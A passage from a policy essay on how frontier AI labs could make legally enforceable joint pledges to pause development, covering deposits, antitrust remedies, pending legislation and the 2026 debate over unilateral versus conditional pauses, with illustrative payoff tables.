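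One solution is to make a government a party to the contract. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), the US Supreme Court let Rhode Island keep $100,000 that a railroad company had put up as a guarantee that it would finish a line on time, even though the state itself had lost no money. The Court reasoned that the guarantee would have been useless if the state had to prove a financial loss, because its interest in the railroad was a public one. A state law had required the guarantee, so the case would be a weaker precedent for a purely private pledge. This suggests that a deposit would be safest if a statute authorized it, as federal law does for coal companies' guarantees.

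Without a statute, the labs could pay rivals up to a reasonable estimate of their losses and send the rest to a public fund. The rivals' share would be easier to defend in court, but it would bring back some of the incentive to make false accusations.

### Boards and bankruptcy

Shareholders might sue the directors for risking so much money. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent company, courts rarely second-guess directors who had no conflict of interest and informed themselves properly. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors have to balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose. Google's parent is an ordinary corporation, so its board would need to explain how the pledge served the company in the long run, perhaps by preventing a disaster that would destroy its business.

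That protection does not cover directors who knowingly break the law. If a lab's lawyers advised that the pledge was probably an illegal cartel, the board could hardly approve it, even if the directors were convinced it would make the world safer.

If a lab goes bankrupt, the trustee handling its bankruptcy might be able to take back its deposit. An American trustee can often recover what a company paid toward existing debts in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy. The trustee can also recover transfers from the previous two years if the company was insolvent and received too little in return. A healthy lab that paid its deposit at the start, in exchange for its rivals' promises, should be fairly safe from both rules, but a struggling lab that added to its deposit shortly before it collapsed would be at risk. The contract should make forfeiture depend on a broken pledge and never on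 the bankruptcy itself, because American courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that penalize a company for going bankrupt.

### What could make a pledge lawful?

The labs have four main ways to reduce the antitrust risk, and each needs help from the government.

| Remedy | Who has to act | What it would do | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | FTC and Justice Department | Explain how the agencies would judge a pause | States and customers could still sue |
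| Business review letter | Justice Department | State whether the department intends to challenge one specific pledge | States and customers could still sue, and the department could change its mind |
| Exemption or legal defense | Congress | Protect pledges that meet certain conditions | The penalty rule, unless the law also authorizes deposits |
| Law that limits development | Congress | Make restraint compulsory | Labs in other countries |

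Guidance is the most modest remedy, and the agencies are already working on it. In December 2024 they withdrew guidelines on collaboration among competitors that had been in force since 2000. On February 23, 2026, they opened a joint inquiry into a replacement, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include AI safety. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead wants the agencies to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason.

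The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, but *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for an exemption and new regulations at the same time. The regulations could keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. The Trump administration has since dismissed the labs' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), critics on the other side of politics, call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

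A business review letter would suit an assurance contract particularly well. The labs could send the Justice Department a complete draft before anyone signed, and the contract could require a favorable reply before it took effect. Several members of the Chamber of Commerce's panel recommended such letters, although one doubted that today's agencies would handle them well.

The president could also use an existing law, the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The attorney general would have to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work, and the president would have to want the labs to slow down.

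### Bills before Congress

Congress already encourages joint research through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, if they are temporary and open to review.

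On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill, and a companion bill appeared in the House the same day. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) describes a defense for developers that collaborate in good faith and only to address a defined AI security risk. A company could still be sued and would have to prove that it qualified for the defense.

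The bill could cover some restraint. The summary in PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* mentions limited delays or restrictions, written notice to the Justice Department's antitrust chief, and court orders to stop conduct that harms competition. U.S. Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, proposed an amendment that also covers strategies to reduce security risks by "delaying". But Schiff's office presents the problem mainly as Chinese companies copying American models, and Senator Banks's office (2026) stresses staying ahead of China. A pledge that responded to a specific security threat would fit those aims much better than a general limit on the pace of development.

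A broad exemption looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give one to the most powerful companies in history. Even the law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability was stuck without a long-term renewal in June 2026, ArcaMax reported, partly because of objections to a government agency with a similar role.

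Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. Of the three main frontier AI bills that the publication Transformer compared in December 2026, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to such a law. It would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Schiff's separate MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but a lab could keep improving its models internally while it waited. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so labs could not cite it as a legal duty to slow down.

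None of the three has become law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. A private pledge could begin sooner if the Justice Department approved it, but a state or a customer could still sue its signers.

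## Is a conditional pledge better than stopping alone?

The legally safest way for a lab to hold back is to stop on its own, without an agreement with its rivals. Some people who fear advanced AI think a lab should do this whatever its rivals do. Several prominent writers on AI debated this view in autumn 2026.

### The case against stopping alone

The blogger Scott Alexander started the dispute on October 31 with *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), which criticized a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", or SURA. On this view, a safety-minded AI company must stop even if it expects its rivals to keep racing. Its employees should quit even if they work on safety, and a safety-minded country should restrict AI even if other countries don't.

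Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause that would hopefully last decades. In his fallback, Plan C, the leading safety-minded companies would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest less careful company lasted. Two companies with a two-month lead, for example, could pause for two months. They would spend that time on alignment research, then release a hopefully safe superintelligence just before the other company overtook them. Alexander wants them to pause late so that their researchers can work with AI that is on the brink of superintelligence.

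Alexander objects that SURA sacrifices Plan C for little or no extra chance of Plan A. A careful company that stops today will have no lead to use later. Anthropic gave a similar warning in June, saying that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on (The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026)). Alexander does not oppose pausing in general. In Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), an imaginary dialogue, one speaker keeps proposing that America and China pause together, and the other keeps objecting that America must not pause alone.

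Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, sided with Alexander. Decker argues that caution takes money and time, so a company needs a lead and some market power to be cautious. If the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, partly because training each new model takes so much computing power that a sudden takeoff is unlikely. Decker therefore thinks a pause now would waste the lead.

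Much of Decker's argument depends on that forecast, which is hard to reconcile with the acceleration that Amodei described in September. If Decker is wrong about the three years, a company that saves its lead for later may wait too long to use it.

### The case for stopping first

Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a frontier lab announces that it has stopped capability research and moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. If the other labs don't follow, it resumes training. The lab can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It can later adapt the definition to what others are willing to do.

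Irving also denied that conditional pledges are simply easier to get than a lone pause. A lab that makes a conditional pledge has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, suggests in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. In the essay Lifland was answering, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

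Two other critics objected to Plan C itself. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that a global pause may well fail and that the fallback matters, but expects reasonable calls to stop to help the fallback too. Mowshowitz also thinks people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) argued that Plan C amounts in practice to racing, because the careful companies speed up now to widen their lead and the pause comes later. Any group that considers itself the good guys could justify racing in the same way. Buterin would rather follow rules that make the world better if everybody follows them, and thinks AI circles around San Francisco have slipped into "small-coalition" thinking.

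Alexander answered that if people try for a bargain and fail, they should not then demand that the better side surrender. For example, nobody should ask Ukraine to give up because war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace (2026) quoted this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and offered a different comparison, in which some Mexican drug cartels plan to overthrow the government and a second militia plans to do it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that had defeated the cartels would hardly reward the militia.

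### What one lab's stop achieves

These comparisons make different assumptions about what happens when one lab stops, and the four-lab example helps show the differences. In the prisoner's dilemma version, a lab that stops alone loses 15, but each of its three rivals gains 10. The four labs together are 15 better off, so a lab that cared about all of them equally would stop even if nobody followed. In the stag hunt version, a lab that stops alone loses 25 and helps nobody. Alexander's comparison with Ukraine fits that case. Decker describes a case worse than either, in which a careful lab increases the danger by stopping because a careless one takes the lead.

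There is little evidence about which of these is closest to the truth. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, give one reason to think that a stop would help. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill (to train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal. But this argument assumes that all the American companies slow down. If only one stopped, Chinese companies could still copy the others.

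A contract cannot satisfy someone who thinks building dangerous AI is simply wrong, because every signer goes on building if the threshold isn't reached. A lab that shares Pace's view should stop anyway, and it could still sign a contract to bring in rivals that don't share that view.

### Stop first or sign first?

Irving's plan is also a conditional commitment, because the lab stops first and whether it stays stopped depends on its rivals. The choice is therefore between stopping before the others have agreed to and stopping on the same day as they do.

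Suppose the payoffs in the four-lab example build up evenly over a year, and rivals need two months to decide. Under an assurance contract, all four labs keep racing for those two months, whereas under Irving's plan one of them has already stopped. The table gives that lab's payoff for the year.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Lab signs a contract, and all four restrain after two months | 12.5 | 12.5 |
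| Lab signs a contract, and it fails | 0 | 0 |
| Lab stops first, and the others follow after two months | 10 | 8.3 |
| Lab stops first, nobody follows, and it resumes | −2.5 | −4.2 |

Stopping first lowers the lab's payoff by 2.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 4.2 in the stag hunt, whether or not anyone follows. From the lab's own point of view, stopping first is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of joint restraint by at least 20 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma or 33 in the stag hunt. A two-week stop would need to raise the chance by only about 4 or 7 points, respectively, but two weeks may be too short for a rival's board to decide anything.

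In a stag hunt with no contract, if one lab stops first, the confidence the other labs need in each other to stop too falls from about 86% to about 79%. A threshold contract helps more, because a lab can sign it safely with hardly any confidence in its rivals.

The threat to resume should be credible in the stag hunt, because a lab that stayed stopped while a rival raced would give up 25 a year. The threat is weaker in the prisoner's dilemma, because once two rivals have joined the first lab in stopping, the three would rather stay stopped without the fourth than resume. A contract with a threshold of four at least makes it explicit beforehand that three are not enough, even if the last lab doubts that the others would resume.

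The figures also depend on the assumption that a lab can start again as easily as it stopped. In the forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy worries that a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", because AI progress depends on investment, which depends on momentum. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace sees little risk that stopping would delay AI for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable.

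Both are writing about AI development as a whole. A single lab that paused would face the more ordinary risk of losing investors and researchers to a competitor. Irving's idea of reassigning researchers to products would reduce that risk, because the products would keep earning money. If a conditional contract fails to take effect, the lab doesn't have to pause and so avoids the risk.

A lab could also do both by publishing a contract, signing it, and stopping for the first two weeks of the signing period. It would risk 0.6 in the prisoner's dilemma or 1.0 in the stag hunt, and its rivals would have definite terms to agree to.

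### Acting on ambiguous evidence

Irving's point about evidence is a good objection to promises like Anthropic's June promise to slow or pause if others "verifiably" did. Someone at Anthropic would have to decide whether a quiet quarter at OpenAI was restraint, a failed training run or a bluff.

A signed threshold removes that problem at the start, because anyone can check whether three rivals have signed by March 1, even if it is hard to tell whether they have slowed down. Afterwards, the labs still need to know whether the others are complying, and the contract leaves that question to an adjudicator. Under the moderate standard of proof described earlier, the adjudicator would still miss 30% of breaches. A lab that suspected a rival of cheating would also have to keep restraining itself until the ruling or risk losing its own deposit.

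A conditional pledge also needs a clear trigger. Plan C is supposed to begin when AI is close to superintelligence, but the companies could argue for months about whether it is, and each would have a reason to say it is not. A date or an amount of training computation would be an easier trigger to apply, but might start the pause at the wrong time.

Irving's plan is ambiguous too, because the lab has to judge whether rivals have followed it when deciding whether to resume. A rival might, for example, delay one model but keep training two others. While the lab is unsure, though, it stays stopped, whereas a lab waiting for proof before it stops keeps racing. That is a real advantage if the danger is as great as Irving's side believes. But a lab that loses ground every week will be tempted to decide that nobody has followed, so it would do well to name an outside adjudicator for this question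 too.

Deposits could also repair a weakness in Plan C. Alexander writes that the plan depends on making sure companies spend their lead when the time comes, and accepts that they might fail to agree on a pause. The companies could sign and pay deposits now, which would be a stronger commitment than good intentions. But this meets only half of Buterin's objection. If the pledge began in a year, the signers would be free to race until then, and each would want to be in front when the pause started. A speed limit that began immediately and was open to every lab on the same terms, including Chinese ones, would be much closer to a rule that everybody could follow.

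### An excuse or a test?

A lab gives up nothing by saying that it would stop if the others did. The lab may be sincere, and *Pacing the Frontier* describes the "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. But a lab can also use that pressure as an excuse never to stop. When the chief executives endorsed a slower pace in September, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* suggested they might be making a strategic retreat. They had published no terms or deadline, so nobody could test whether they meant it.

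If one lab published a contract it had already signed, everyone could see by the deadline whether each of the other labs had signed, refused or stayed silent. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post, makes a similar point about individuals. It distinguishes people who work on building superintelligence safely because they want to help from people who want status and have persuaded themselves that they must get there first because they would be the safest. The post predicts that people in the second group, if asked to support the alternative plan, for example by signing a public statement, will find a reason not to.

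The test can give false results in both directions. A lab that wants to look good could write terms it knows its rivals will reject, such as a demand that every Chinese developer sign, and then blame them when the deal fails. The lab's offer would be more convincing if it also left money in escrow. Keeping the $43 billion needed for a 60-day pledge there during a 60-day signing period would cost the lab about $1.1 billion at the rates of return used earlier. Stopping first is even more convincing, because the lab cannot recover the lost time.

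A lab might also have honest grounds for refusing. It may think the terms are too weak, or its lawyers may have warned that the contract is an illegal cartel. If a lab refuses, the sponsor should therefore ask it to publish the terms it would accept. If it can't name any, its rivals can infer that it is probably unwilling to stop under any agreement.

Decker adds that companies may distrust the people asking. They could see warnings about danger as a ploy, like a ceasefire proposed by an enemy who is at a disadvantage and wants time to recover. An offer is therefore most believable when it comes from a lab that is ahead and plainly wants to go on building AI. Decker also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment has been solved, so a "pause" would really be a permanent stop. This is a fair objection to a pledge that lasts until AI is proven safe, but not to one that ends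 after 60 days. When that pledge ends, however, the labs may start again with the problem unsolved.

### When outsiders catch up

Alexander, Decker and Anthropic all object that restraint by careful developers lets careless ones catch up. A contract among four labs doesn't avoid this, because somebody will always be outside it. How long the signers can hold back depends on their lead and on how much faster the outsider is moving. If they are six months ahead, the outsider catches up after six months divided by the difference between its speed and theirs, where 1 is full speed.

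| Signers' speed | Outsider keeps going at full speed | Outsider slows to 75% with less to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | 8 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 24 months |

The 75% only illustrates Lifland and Halstead's group's argument about copying. The table also makes the half-speed option look better than it is, because the signers keep advancing. When the outsider catches up after the signers have spent 12 months at half speed, it matches models that are six months' work more advanced than those the signers started with.

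One remedy is for the pledge to take effect only if every developer that could catch up before it ends has signed. For a complete stop of 60 days, that means any developer less than 60 days behind. Requiring more signatures than necessary is risky, because each required signer can veto the pledge.

An expiry date limits how much the signers can lose to anyone outside the pledge. An outsider that moves at the signers' normal speed can cut their lead by at most two months during a 60-day pledge. Three such pledges in a row would use up a six-month lead, so the labs should measure the lead again before each renewal.

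The contract could also release its signers if an outsider passed a stated mark, for example by scoring as well on agreed tests as the signers' best model did when the pledge began. Outsiders may hide their progress, so if they usually keep new models secret for three months, the release should come when they appear to be three months away from the mark. A signer that wanted to escape the pledge might help an outsider reach the mark by selling it computing power or licensing it technology, so the contract should treat such help as a breach.

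This clause is unlikely to bring careless developers in. A fifth lab that joins the four signers gets five times the value it places on each lab's restraint, minus 25. If its refusal would release the others, refusing gets it nothing, so it joins only if it values each lab's restraint at more than 5. A developer that doubts the danger probably doesn't, so it would rather let the agreement collapse.

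Complete release may also be an overreaction. In the prisoner's dilemma version, each of the four signers would lose the payoff of 15 it still gets while a fifth lab races, so release makes sense only if the outsider's lead would do each of them more harm than that. A better clause would let the signers speed up just enough to stay ahead, much as Lifland wants the United States to resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". Signers with a six-month lead could agree to keep at least two months of it. They could then stop completely for four months and then move no faster than the outsider.
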